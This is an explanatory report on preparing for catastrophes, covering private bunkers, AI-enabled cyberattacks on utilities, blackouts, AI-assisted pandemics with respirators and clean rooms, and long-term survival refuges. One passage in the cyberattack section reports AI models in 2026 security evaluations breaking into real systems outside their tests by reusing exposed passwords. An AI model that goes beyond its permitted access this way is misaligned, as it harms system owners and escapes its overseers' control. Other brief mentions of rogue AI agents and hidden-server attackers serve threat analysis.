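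A private shelter also takes little from anyone else. Its steel and concrete are a tiny part of what the construction industry uses, and a family with its own food and water doesn't need to compete for emergency supplies. The stronger complaint is about land. Zuckerberg's holdings on Kauai now exceed 2,300 acres, according to Fortune (2026), and many of the island's residents struggle to afford a home. But nearly all of that land is ranch, and the complaint would apply even without a shelter there.

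Baxter raises the more serious objection that the very rich have less reason to support public protection the more they spend on private fortresses. At the Swiss fee, $2 million would pay for about 1,100 shelter places. But Zuckerberg could easily afford both, and Baxter offers no evidence that any owner has opposed public shelters or cut back on giving because of a private one. The United States stopped stocking public shelters decades before any of these people were rich. The objection would be stronger if having a refuge made AI developers more willing to risk other people's safety, since the resulting harm could far exceed the cost of the shelter.

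## A cyberattack on power, water and payments

The AI companies' rehearsals for a large cyberattack are mostly about politics. According to Curi, executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies want to shape the laws Congress would turn to after an attack, so they put most of their effort into educating members of Congress. Curi mentions no plans to supply water or fuel. Utilities, governments and households would have to cope with the outage.

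RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who was behind the attack. A government that mistook rogue agents for an enemy's hackers might retaliate against an innocent country.

### What AI can do to a network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and tests whether a model can take them over without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these attacks. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, but the network was small and weakly defended. By December two OpenAI models had passed a much harder test with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and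 GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had the models' safeguards turned off, so the public versions should be less helpful to an attacker.

Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates the office network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, not a power station, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Another test, Cooling Tower, is closer to an attack on power or water because it involves an industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported in May that Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. However, the attacker started inside the network, and nobody was defending it. So there is good evidence that AI can break into fairly secure office networks,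 but weaker evidence that it can shut down a working utility.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to get that rating. This means that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%, but neither solved any in the top category.

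The length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months by February 2026, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. That is almost a sixfold increase in a year, and the next two models AISI tested were above the trend.

Developers try to keep the strongest abilities away from attackers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same model offered in two forms, one with strong cyber safeguards for everybody and a less restricted one for approved organizations. This delays attackers, but probably not for long. AISI found that leading models with downloadable weights performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, and people can often remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. If the gap stays the same, by mid-2027 anyone will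 be able to download a model about as good at cyber tasks as the best models of late 2026.

An AI model might also start an attack that no person intended. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems outside the tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Partly because of such incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low" in the *System Card* (2026) for its September models.

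### Whether defenders can keep up

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects defenders to keep a structural advantage because they own the systems and can change them. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reports that a government pilot with frontier AI found hundreds of potential security problems in official networks. Britain is putting £70 million into a center that will look for weaknesses across the country's infrastructure and economy, and £60 million into the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents.

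Dave Chismon, a senior official at the same agency, is less optimistic about the near future. An attacker's AI can detect at once whether a break-in worked, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. Defenders have to use AI on live systems, where a bad fix can cause the outage it was supposed to prevent, so a person has to approve each risky step. This seems especially true of utilities, which often run old equipment that they can't easily switch off for repairs.

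Security experts mostly agree on which systems are at risk. Several experts interviewed for Axios' *The Big One* (2026) pointed to water and electricity. An open letter from more than 100 companies lists hospitals, water treatment plants and the infrastructure that carries internet traffic, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026). Many of the signers sell security products, but the list is sensible.

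Still, as of early November experts had not seen attacks increase in line with the growing number of newly discovered flaws. The NCSC considers it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. But an attack that locked a water company's billing computers would fulfill that forecast even if the water supply was unaffected. The insiders who told Axios to expect a major event within a year may be right, but nothing like it has happened, so they were relying on judgment.

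### The first hours

No cyberattack has yet blacked out a whole country, so the best evidence about the consequences comes from other outages. On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power shortly after 12:30 p.m. Investigators blamed excessive voltage that spread through the grid and found no sign of a cyberattack. Rescuers got about 35,000 passengers off stranded trains. Many shops took only cash, and phone service faded as batteries at the masts ran down. Nearly everyone had power again by the next morning.

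In 2011 Thomas Petermann and colleagues studied for the German parliament how a long blackout would unfold. Cash machines, card terminals and fuel pumps stop almost at once. Most mobile phone masts have battery power for a few hours at best. Water keeps flowing for a while where it runs downhill from a tower or reservoir, but people on upper floors soon lose pressure. Hospitals switch to generators, which usually have fuel for a day or two.

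By the second or third day, the failures begin to make each other worse. Most filling stations can't pump fuel out of their underground tanks, so trucks can't reach supermarkets and hospital generators are hard to refill. Refrigerated food spoils. Without water, toilets stop flushing and fires are harder to put out. The German researchers expected medical care to break down almost completely by the end of the first week unless help came from outside the affected area.

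An attack could also disable payments or phones without cutting off power. In July 2022 a faulty update at the Canadian company Rogers cut off more than 12 million customers for about a day and stopped debit card payments across the country. In December 2023 hackers wiped thousands of servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest phone company, and some of its 24 million subscribers waited days for service. People managed because they could use other networks or pay in cash. An attack on several networks at once would take away those alternatives.

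### Outages that last for days or months

| Outage | Who lost power | How long | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, cyberattack, 2015 | about 225,000 customers | up to 6 hours | none reported |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | more than 50 million people | less than a day for nearly everyone | about 8 reported |
| Texas, winter storm, 2021 | 4.5 million homes and businesses at the peak | 42 hours on average | 246 |
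| Puerto Rico, Hurricane Maria, 2017 | 3.3 million people | 84 days on average by the end of the year | about 3,000 |

The death rate in Puerto Rico was roughly 6,000 times as high as in Spain and Portugal, although the outage was only about 170 times as long. Some of the difference comes from the hurricane itself, and some from how deaths were counted. The Puerto Rican figure is an estimate of all deaths above the normal number, while the Iberian one includes only deaths that reporters linked to the blackout. But the hurricane and the counting are unlikely to explain most of such a large gap. Deaths probably rise much faster than the length of an outage, because people can get through the first days on batteries, stored medicine and help from elsewhere.

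The causes of death show which preparations would have helped. In Texas, the state health department attributed 161 of the 246 deaths to cold and 19 to carbon monoxide, which people often inhale when they run a generator or burn charcoal indoors. In the Iberian blackout, fumes from a family's own generator killed three of its members. When Nishant Kishore and colleagues surveyed 3,299 Puerto Rican households, relatives blamed about a third of the deaths after the storm on delayed or interrupted medical care. Hunger and thirst were not major causes of death in any of these outages, partly because relief arrived.

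### Restarting a grid and rebuilding one

An outage lasts months only if something breaks that people cannot quickly repair or work around. After an ordinary grid collapse, the equipment is mostly intact. Operators start a few plants that need no outside electricity, such as hydroelectric dams, and use them to start others. Spain could also draw power from France and Morocco. From the end of 2026, Britain's grid operator must be able to restore 60% of demand in each region within 24 hours and all demand nationally within five days.

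Recovering from an attack on the control computers may not take much longer if crews can run the grid by hand. In 2015 hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian power companies and damaged their control systems. Staff drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, and the companies ran parts of the grid manually for months afterward. A newer grid with fewer local staff and no manual switches might have stayed down much longer.

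Physical damage is harder to fix. Large transformers can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers build most of them to order. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the wait for one at 80 to 210 weeks in 2024. In a 2007 experiment, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator with computer commands. But destroying hundreds of transformers at once would require defeating many different protective devices, some of which aren't connected to any network.

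Even then, a damaged grid can usually still deliver some power. Russia has hit Ukraine's power stations and substations with missiles and drones since 2022, and Ukraine has mostly rationed electricity by the hour. A few hours of power a day are enough to fill water towers, charge phones and pump fuel. To black out a whole country for months, attackers would probably have to wreck repairs as fast as crews made them, which a capable AI system might be able to do.

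### Three days of food and water

In March 2025 the European Commission urged every household in the EU to keep enough supplies for at least 72 hours. Denmark and Finland also advise three days, while Sweden and Norway now advise a week. The official lists are similar and include about three liters of water per person per day, food that needs little cooking, medicine, warm clothing, a light, a battery radio and some cash. The Dutch central bank suggests €70 in cash per adult and €30 per child.

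Many people have not followed this advice. In a 2024 Eurobarometer survey, more than half of respondents did not feel well prepared for a disaster, and in a 2023 US government survey, only about half of Americans said they were prepared. These figures reflect how prepared people feel, which is only a rough guide to whether they have food and water stored at home.

Three days of supplies would last several times longer than an outage like the Iberian one. They also help people who have no supplies, because if most households can stay home for three days, relief workers can concentrate on those who can't, such as patients on home oxygen. The supplies would help much less in an outage like Puerto Rico's. Food alone would not have prevented most of the deaths in Texas, where blankets and carbon monoxide alarms might have saved more lives.

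The supplies are cheap for a country of ten million people, roughly Portugal's population. The US government's low-cost food plan allowed $994 a month for a family of four in fiscal 2026, or about $25 per person for three days. Adding $5 for bottles to fill with tap water makes $30 per person, or $300 million for the whole country. Families could replace the food as they ate it, so they would pay most of this only once.

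People wouldn't need a bunker in a blackout. At the prices given earlier, 100,000 bunker places, enough for 1% of the same population, would cost $175 million at the Swiss fee, $500 million in small steel shelters and $12.5 billion in large steel bunkers with generators and air filters. The Swiss places come without food or fuel. For the price of the large bunkers, which would leave 99% of people without a place, the country could buy everyone's three-day supplies more than 40 times.

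### Public measures

A government can protect people in ways no household can. Manual switches and crews trained to use them are probably the best value, as Ukraine found. Spare transformers cost perhaps $10 million each, but 30 of them would cost no more than the food and water in the example. Spares must fit the sites where they might be needed, which is easier if utilities agree on a few standard designs.

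Hospitals and care homes need generators most of all. After Hurricane Irma knocked out the air conditioning at a Florida nursing home in 2017, 12 residents died, even though a hospital across the street had power. Florida now requires nursing homes to have backup power and enough fuel to keep residents cool for four days. Fuel stations also need generators, because without power they can't pump the fuel in their underground tanks.

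Cash helps only if shops will take it and can add up a bill without a computer. Sweden, where few people still use cash, has pushed banks and shops to let customers buy essentials by card even when the network is down. Food reserves matter in longer emergencies. Finland stores at least six months' worth of grain, but mills and bakeries need power to turn it into bread, so using the reserve during a blackout depends on generators.

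### A refuge with months of fuel

A well-stocked private refuge would be most useful in an outage that outlasts an ordinary household's supplies but not the refuge's. The 84 days that the average Puerto Rican household went without power fit this description. A generator that burns a liter an hour would use about 2,000 liters of diesel in that time, at a cost of a few thousand dollars. A family that ran only a refrigerator, lights and a water pump could use much less fuel, or rely on solar panels and a battery.

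All of this works just as well above ground, where the family can also see what is happening and help its neighbors. But neither a house nor a bunker offers dialysis or surgery, and many Puerto Ricans died without such care. Someone with a serious illness may be safer near a hospital with a good generator than in a remote refuge with a year of fuel.

### Feeding people if industry stops

The worst case is a loss of electricity across most of the world for a year or more. Nobody seems to have published a model supporting the popular claim that 90% of Americans would then die within a year. The claim goes back to a 2008 congressional hearing, where a congressman cited the figure from a novel and the head of a commission on electromagnetic attack called it about right.

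Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues estimated in 2024 that if farms lost the fertilizer, pesticides and fuel that industry supplies, yields of corn, rice, soybeans and wheat would fall by 15 to 37% in the first year, depending on the crop, with careful rationing of existing stocks. Once the stocks were gone, the losses would be 35 to 48%. Parts of Europe and the Americas could lose up to 75%, while most African countries would lose much less because their farmers use less fertilizer, pesticide and fuel.

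There might still be almost enough food. The world grows about 2.9 billion tonnes of cereals a year. After losses of 35 to 48%, between 185 and 230 kilograms a year would remain for each of 8.2 billion people, and an adult needs roughly 225. People also eat potatoes, beans, vegetables and fish. But a large share of grain now goes to animals and biofuel, so governments would have to redirect it to people within months. This problem is much easier than a nuclear winter because crops would still get normal sunlight.

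Moving the grain would be harder than growing it. Most people in rich countries live far from the fields, and the trucks, trains and ports between them depend on fuel and electricity. David Denkenberger and colleagues have proposed going back to draft animals and running vehicles on gas from heated wood, as hundreds of thousands of European drivers did during the Second World War. They also want governments to set up shortwave radios in advance so people could still receive instructions. Nobody has tried these methods at the scale required, and a country that started only after the power failed would probably be too late to save its cities.

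A private refuge with a year's food would get its occupants through the first shortage, which would probably be the most violent. They would then need what many poor farmers already have: seeds, hand tools, land and people who know how to farm without machinery. Most buyers of steel bunkers have none of these.

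## An AI-assisted pandemic: closed islands, respirators and clean rooms

Unlike a cyberattack, which leaves people able to go outside and help their neighbors, a pandemic spreads through contact, so a household or country that isolates itself gets real protection. Several governments closed their borders to COVID-19 and kept deaths very low for about two years. A disease designed with the help of AI could be much harder to keep out.

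### How much AI helps an attacker

AI developers now treat their best models as able to help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. Anthropic did so for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. OpenAI rates both of its GPT-6.2 models "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Developing a new weapon takes rare experts, whom Anthropic thinks its models cannot yet replace. But Anthropic called this judgment "much less clear" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups.

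In Anthropic's latest exercise with specialists, 27 of 32 participants said that they could not have finished their task in 16 hours without the model (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). But no submission has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or important. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's model as highly capable in biology but not a distinct step up from earlier ones.

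Beginners got less help from older models. In a 2025 trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on practical tasks, and those given AI models did not do significantly better than those with only the internet. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial's records in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that bad advice from the models may explain part of this result. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial might well find a larger effect.

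In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) puts the number of cases at five. Research that could support a weapon often has peaceful uses too, so these cases don't prove that anyone was building one.

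For now, the main danger is that more people could produce known diseases, some of which already have a vaccine or drug. General defenses, which work against any disease, would matter most if AI became able to replace the experts.

### Why barriers work against a pathogen

A pathogen has to get inside a person's body to do harm, and it can't look for a way around a barrier. Andrew Snyder-Beattie set out a defense plan built on these weaknesses in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit with a podcast. He runs the biosecurity program at Coefficient Giving, a large funder then called Open Philanthropy.

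Snyder-Beattie grants that attackers have a huge cost advantage. After the September 11 attacks, the United States paid more than $1 billion for enough vaccine to cover its whole population against a single disease, and he estimates that an attacker might spend a thousandth of that or less. An attacker can also choose a disease that existing vaccines don't cover, but filters and walls stop particles regardless of what they contain.

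He imagines ten people in ten connected boxes. If an attacker infects the first person, the defender may be unable to save that person but can still wall off the other nine.

### Countries that closed their borders

*Pandemic Refuges* (Baum and Adams, 2022) studies places that did this with COVID-19. The table gives the official totals up to January 18, 2022, when Western Australia was still closed and the rest of Australia had just reopened.

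| Place | Cases per 100,000 people | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| China | 9 | 0.4 |
| Western Australia | 49 | 0.3 |
| New Zealand | 307 | 1.1 |
| Victoria, Australia | 7,153 | 25 |
| United States | 19,553 | 255 |

Western Australia had lost about nine people out of 2.7 million. At New Zealand's death rate, the United States would have lost about 3,600 people instead of 844,000.

Official figures miss many cases. Modelers at the University of Washington estimated that China had nearly 150 times as many infections as it reported, and some observers also doubted its death count. But the same modelers put New Zealand's death rate at about one two-hundredth of the American rate, so differences in counting don't explain the gap.

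Geography alone doesn't explain which places succeeded either. Trinidad and Tobago is a country of islands but reported 228 deaths per 100,000, while China borders 14 countries by land and was where the pandemic began. The successful places also tested widely, quarantined arrivals and stamped out the outbreaks that got through, so the figures reflect the combined effect of all these measures.

They could keep trading. Western Australia produces more than half of Australia's exports, mostly from mining, and was the only Australian state whose economy grew in 2019–20, although its tourism industry suffered badly. Baum and Adams call such places "open" refuges because they keep some contact with the outside world, unlike "closed" refuges, which allow none. An open refuge is riskier for its own people, but it can supply everyone else with iron, food or vaccines.

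### How the closures ended

All three places eventually gave up on keeping the virus out, and how well their people fared depended largely on vaccination.

New Zealand stopped trying to eliminate the virus in October 2021, after a lockdown had failed to stop the Delta variant in Auckland. It reopened its border in stages between February and July 2022, when more than 90% of people aged 12 and over had received two vaccine doses. Western Australia reopened in early March 2022, after closing its border for 697 days. The Omicron variant had begun to spread there a few weeks earlier, and with most people vaccinated, the state decided that stricter isolation was no longer worthwhile.

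China held out until December 2022, when the government dropped most restrictions after protests in many cities. Only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster dose. According to Snyder-Beattie, Omicron infected about 80% of the population within six weeks. Hong Xiao and colleagues later estimated 1.87 million extra deaths in two months, or about 130 per 100,000 people. That is about half the rate the United States had reported by January 2022, but China could have saved many of those people by vaccinating more of the elderly before reopening.

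Baum and Adams suspect that an open refuge may be unable to keep out a disease as infectious as Omicron. A deadlier disease would give people a stronger reason to accept strict rules, but it could also disable the staff who enforce them. One encouraging case comes from the 1918 influenza pandemic, which was much deadlier than COVID-19. American Samoa turned ships away and had no influenza deaths, while neighboring Western Samoa let a ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people.

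Without a vaccine, a closed country could not safely reopen until the disease died out elsewhere, which might never happen.

### Diseases that arrive before anyone notices

Closing a border also works only if the disease is still outside the country. Before COVID-19, about 19,000 people entered New Zealand on an average day. If one traveler in 100,000 carried a new disease, an infected person would arrive about every five days. COVID-19 made people ill within days, so the government had a reason to act and could find most of the cases already in the country.

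A disease that took months to cause symptoms would reach nearly every country before any had a reason to close its borders. People with HIV usually have no serious symptoms for eight to ten years, and the virus had spread for decades before doctors discovered it in the 1980s. HIV doesn't spread through the air, but an engineered disease with a similar delay might. Two weeks of quarantine would not reveal such an infection unless scientists already had a test for it. An attacker could also release a disease in several countries at once, including those with the best border controls.

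### Respirators for people who have to go out

Snyder-Beattie's plan has four parts: respirators, protected buildings, early detection, and medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs. The first three are mainly meant to allow more time for the fourth.

Snyder-Beattie recommends elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber or silicone masks with replaceable filters. A set of filters lasts about six months in use, and an unused mask keeps for about 20 years. The mask has a protection factor of around 100, so the wearer breathes in about 1% of the particles in the air. A mask without an exhalation valve also filters the air going out, so between two people wearing this kind, exposure falls by a factor of 100 × 100, or 10,000. He told 80,000 Hours that this should stop even measles, the most contagious known virus, because there is a limit to how many particles a person can breathe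 out.

Estimates of how many Americans would have to leave home to keep power, water and hospitals running range from 12 to 45 million. Forty million respirators at $50 each would cost $2 billion, or $100 million a year over their 20-year storage life. If there were only a one in a hundred chance that Americans would need them in that time, and they then saved only one American in a hundred, the expected cost would be about $59,000 per life saved. That is far below the $10 million or more that American regulators are usually willing to spend to prevent a death.

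Snyder-Beattie hopes to bring the price down to $10 by using cheaper silicone and a simpler design. Forty million masks would then cost $400 million, which private donors could afford if governments did nothing. In 2026 ProEquip, a nonprofit his team funds, was working on a stockpile for essential workers in the United States. The team wants most of these workers to have a mask within 24 hours of an alarm.

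A mask with a factor of 100 gives that much protection only while it fits and stays on. Snyder-Beattie says this type fits about 90% of faces without training, which leaves four million of those 40 million workers needing another size or design. Beards break the seal, moisture collects inside, and the mask is hard to talk through. At the time of the interview, he had not worn one for a full working week.

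Taking the mask off is probably a bigger problem than fit. A worker who removes it for half an hour of a ten-hour shift breathes 5% of the shift's air unfiltered, which lowers the average protection factor from 100 to about 17. If two coworkers take their masks off during the same half hour, their combined protection factor falls from 10,000 to about 20. Workers therefore need to eat alone or somewhere with clean air.

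### Clean air indoors

Biohardening means making ordinary buildings resistant to pathogens. A household needs little of it against a disease that spreads only between people, because staying home without visitors works about as well. Hospitals and workplaces need it more, and everyone would need it if the pathogen could survive outdoors.

In a clean room, a fan pushes outside air in through a HEPA filter, which catches at least 99.97% of particles, even those of the size that is hardest to catch. The fan also keeps the pressure inside slightly higher than outside, as in a Swiss shelter, so unfiltered air doesn't leak in.

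A clean room's air pressure matters as much as its filter, because positive pressure keeps unfiltered air from leaking in. A HEPA filter reduces particles by a factor of more than 3,000, but if 1% of the incoming air leaks in around it, the reduction for the whole room is only about 97-fold.

This works well in purpose-built rooms, which laboratories use to keep mice without working immune systems alive and hospitals use to protect patients. Nobody has shown that ordinary families can do the same at home. Snyder-Beattie says about 60% of American houses have a furnace fan strong enough to push air through a HEPA filter, and that people might be able to make filters from household insulation. But he told 80,000 Hours that these ideas had been worked out only on paper. By 2026 his colleagues had run rough tests with tape and towels, which reduced the hardest-to-catch particles by a factor of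 about 30. They want untrained households to be able to reach a factor of 1,000 and maintain it for at least a week.

Disinfecting vapor is another option. Propylene glycol, an ingredient of theatrical fog, and the related chemical triethylene glycol kill airborne germs by drying them out and damaging their outer membranes, even when there is too little vapor to see. In tests in military barracks in the 1940s, such vapors reduced airborne germs by a factor of up to about 10,000. Snyder-Beattie expects a factor of only about 30 in a normal building, because air keeps moving in and out. The vapor would also work less well alongside a fan that creates positive pressure, because the fan would blow it out faster.

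The United States already makes enough triethylene glycol to treat all its industrial floor space and some of its homes, and people can spread it with a humidifier or a damp towel. Triethylene glycol seems very safe, but researchers should study the effects of breathing it for months. Ultraviolet lamps also kill germs, but there are too few to protect most buildings within the next couple of years.

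### How much time detection buys

Doctors usually discover a new disease when several patients have symptoms that the standard tests can't explain. This worked fairly well in Wuhan, where scientists sequenced the COVID-19 virus within two weeks of the first known cluster. In Seattle, though, clinics sent early patients home because they seemed to have flu.

People without symptoms rarely see a doctor, so scientists have to look for a symptomless disease in people who seem healthy. They can do this with metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for one disease at a time. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, which Snyder-Beattie's program funds, samples sewage from more than 20 areas of the United States. In one Missouri city, it found that influenza C, which doctors rarely test for, was about as common as influenza A. This is good evidence that the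 method can find infections nobody was looking for.

Suppose infections double every three days. If scientists detect the disease when 0.1% of people have caught it, everyone will be infected after about ten more doublings, or about 30 days. At 1%, the level the observatory hoped to reach by the end of 2025, only about 20 days are left. Real epidemics slow as fewer people remain to infect, so there would be somewhat more time. Each extra ten days of warning requires detecting the disease at a tenth of the level, which takes about ten times as much sequencing.

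Thirty days is plenty of time to hand out masks from a stockpile, but not enough to develop a vaccine. COVID-19 vaccines took almost a year, and the international goal for the next pandemic is 100 days. Researchers have been trying to make an HIV vaccine for 40 years without success. Snyder-Beattie suspects that medicine will eventually be able to stop any pathogen, because anything that copies itself has working parts that a drug could block. He calls the idea speculative, and people might have to rely on masks and clean rooms for a long time before anyone could confirm it.

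### Mirror bacteria

The hardest case is a pathogen that survives outdoors. Many of the molecules in living things come in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, and all known life uses the same set. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite set, so the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognize it. Nobody has made one, and most of the scientists who once wanted to now argue against it. If someone released one, Snyder-Beattie puts the chance of catastrophe between 10% and 80%. Small amounts might persist in soil and dust almost everywhere, so staying away from other people would not be enough. Every home would need filtered air, and cutting exposure 100-fold might be too little for people who had to go outside. Switching all American antibiotic production to human use would cover only about a tenth of the population.

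### Food, power and years indoors

The workers who go out keep everyone else supplied with food. Shanghai's lockdown in the spring of 2022 was so strict that people could not get enough to eat, although farms and warehouses were still full. A pandemic plan therefore has to include truck drivers and shop staff as well as nurses and power engineers.

If crops died too, the United States would have about 18 months of food, counting the grain it now feeds to animals. Many European countries would have closer to six months. Snyder-Beattie's researchers calculated that Americans could then live on bacteria that feed on natural gas, which companies already grow as fish food. This would take about 15% of the country's gas, 6% of its electricity and roughly $500 billion of new equipment. The calculation shows that there is enough energy to feed everyone, but not that a country in lockdown could build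 the factories in time.

People can also survive isolation for years if others look after them. David Vetter, an American boy born without a working immune system, lived in sterile plastic enclosures until he was 12, but he depended on nurses, engineers and his parents outside. A family in a sealed bedroom would have to maintain its own fans and filters. Isolation is much easier to bear when a whole country shares it. GCRI, the research institute that published a summary of Baum and Adams's work, points out that people in places that kept COVID-19 out could live fairly normally.

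The plan is weakest against an attacker who launches several kinds of attack at once. A cyberattack that cut the power would stop the fans, and a nuclear war would destroy many of the factories that make the drugs. Snyder-Beattie admits the plan could not withstand all of this. He also assumes that governments would find and stop the attacker after the first release, which is less likely if the attacker is an AI system running on many hidden servers. However, he thinks good defenses might make such an attack less tempting.

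### Essential workers or a few bunkers

Respirators for 40 million workers would cost $2 billion. The same money would buy about 16,000 places in large steel bunkers, at the $125,000 a place given earlier.

An expensive bunker also adds little protection in a pandemic, since a house isolates a family almost as well. The family will eventually need medicine, spare parts and food, which will exist only if other people have kept working. Protecting those workers therefore helps bunker owners along with everyone else.

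Sealed refuges make more sense as insurance against extinction, in case the masks fail or people stop wearing them. But if the disease spread without symptoms, the occupants would have to be living there already, which hardly any private owner is willing to do.

Good masks for a family of four would add about $200 to the cost of the year's food priced earlier, and would let the adults go to work.

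## Refuges built to restart civilization

Hardly any owners of private bunkers live in them, so several researchers have proposed refuges with permanent residents. If everyone outside died, the residents would have to feed themselves, raise children and eventually rebuild civilization. Nobody has built such a refuge, and according to the best-known critique of the idea, very few catastrophes would call for one.

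### From a hundred farmers to a fleet of submarines

In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, the economist Hanson (2007) observes that the severity of many kinds of disaster seems to follow a power law, meaning that disasters ten times as deadly are rarer by a fixed factor. If that factor is three, the deadlier disasters cause more than three times as many deaths in the long run, so most of the expected harm comes from the very worst events. Hanson thinks wars and earthquakes behave this way. After one of the worst disasters, the number of survivors might fall just above or just below what humanity needs to continue, so a small refuge could make the difference.

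Hanson suggested a refuge that permanently housed about 100 people. A group that small could not run an industrial society and perhaps not even a farming one, so he would fill the refuge with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers. He would stock it with the tools they use, because modern machines would soon break down. But hunters who spent twenty years in a bunker would be out of practice, and their children would never have hunted.

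Jason Matheny argued in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) that refuges on Earth might be more cost-effective than refuges in space. He knew of elaborate bunkers for leaders but no remote, self-sufficient and permanently occupied refuge for humanity. He granted that 100 people would need thousands of years to repopulate the Earth, which he considered a small setback compared with extinction. Growing from 100 people to eight billion would take about 1,800 years at 1% annual growth and 18,000 years at 0.1%.

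In 2014 the philosopher Karim Jebari borrowed an idea from safety engineering. Engineers divide a ship's hull into compartments so that one leak can't sink it, whatever caused the leak. Jebari proposed isolated underground refuges, always staffed and self-sufficient, so that some people could survive a global catastrophe even if nobody had foreseen it.

Baum and colleagues set the most demanding standard, called surface independence. Their ideal refuge has no contact with the Earth's surface, so it must be underground, underwater or in space. Its stored food would take up room and eventually run out. Growing crops would help clean the air but need a lot of energy. Making food chemically would take less energy, though people might not enjoy eating it.

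How residents produce food also affects how hot an underground refuge gets. An adult needs about 100 watts of food energy. If crops grown under lamps turned 1% of the electricity into food, feeding 100 people would take a megawatt, nearly all of which would become heat. A chemical process that was 10% efficient would need only 100 kilowatts. Either way, pipes would have to carry the heat into groundwater, ice or the surrounding rock to keep the refuge from becoming too hot to live in. Cooling is harder at greater depth, because rock gets about 25°C warmer with each kilometer.

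In *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017), Turchin and Green proposed converting one of the US Navy's Ohio-class missile submarines into a refuge. Removing its 24 missiles would let it carry about 1,400 tonnes of supplies, enough for 155 people for five years at 5 kilograms each per day. They think a submarine could last about that long without an overhaul in port. The table gives their main options.

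| Option | People | Time independent of the surface | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds, tools, books and more women on existing submarines | about 1,000 | 4 months | $1–100 million |
| One converted submarine | 100–300 | 6 months | about $1 billion |
| One purpose-built submarine | 200–500 | at least 2 years | $2 billion |
| One giant "ark" | 2,000–5,000 | 10–100 years | $20 billion |
| Ten purpose-built submarines | 2,000–5,000 | at least 2 years | $100 billion |

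These prices are rough estimates, and some are probably far too low. Elsewhere in the paper, Turchin and Green say the ark could cost $100 billion. They also say the Navy's newest missile submarines cost $6 billion each, so $2 billion for one with a titanium hull and a second reactor is hard to believe. Even the converted submarine would cost about $6.5 million per place, about 50 times as much as a large steel bunker.

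In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Turchin and Green look for remote, fertile islands that could support 100 to 1,000 people, perhaps for thousands of years. They compare 15 islands and especially like Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean. It is 3,000 kilometers from the nearest large settlement, has no airport and is home to about 45 people at a research station. But it has no large trees, so survivors might never be able to build a ship and leave. A sophisticated refuge there could be extremely expensive, while storing seeds, books and data on islands where people already live would cost much less.

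### How many people it takes

Ecologists often say that a species needs at least 50 breeding individuals to avoid serious inbreeding in the short run and 500 to keep adapting in the long run. In 2014 Richard Frankham and colleagues argued for doubling both numbers. Inbreeding rises each generation by about 1/(2N), where N is the number of people who have children, adjusted for any imbalance between them. With N at 50, inbreeding rises by 1% per generation and reaches nearly 10% after ten generations, compared with about 6% for the children of first cousins. Inbreeding builds up much more slowly in a group that grows quickly, because N rises with every generation.

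The adjustment matters a lot on a submarine. With M men and F women, N is 4MF/(M + F). A crew of 78 men and 77 women has an N of 155, but a crew of 145 men and 10 women has an N of only 37. Frozen sperm and embryos would help if someone on board knew how to use them.

Genetic studies suggest that about 70 people founded the populations of the Americas, so a well-balanced crew of 155 could probably avoid dying out from inbreeding. In the best case, Turchin and Green think such a crew's descendants might number a million after about 300 years. That would take growth of 2.9% a year, close to the rate in today's fastest-growing countries, which have vaccines and antibiotics.

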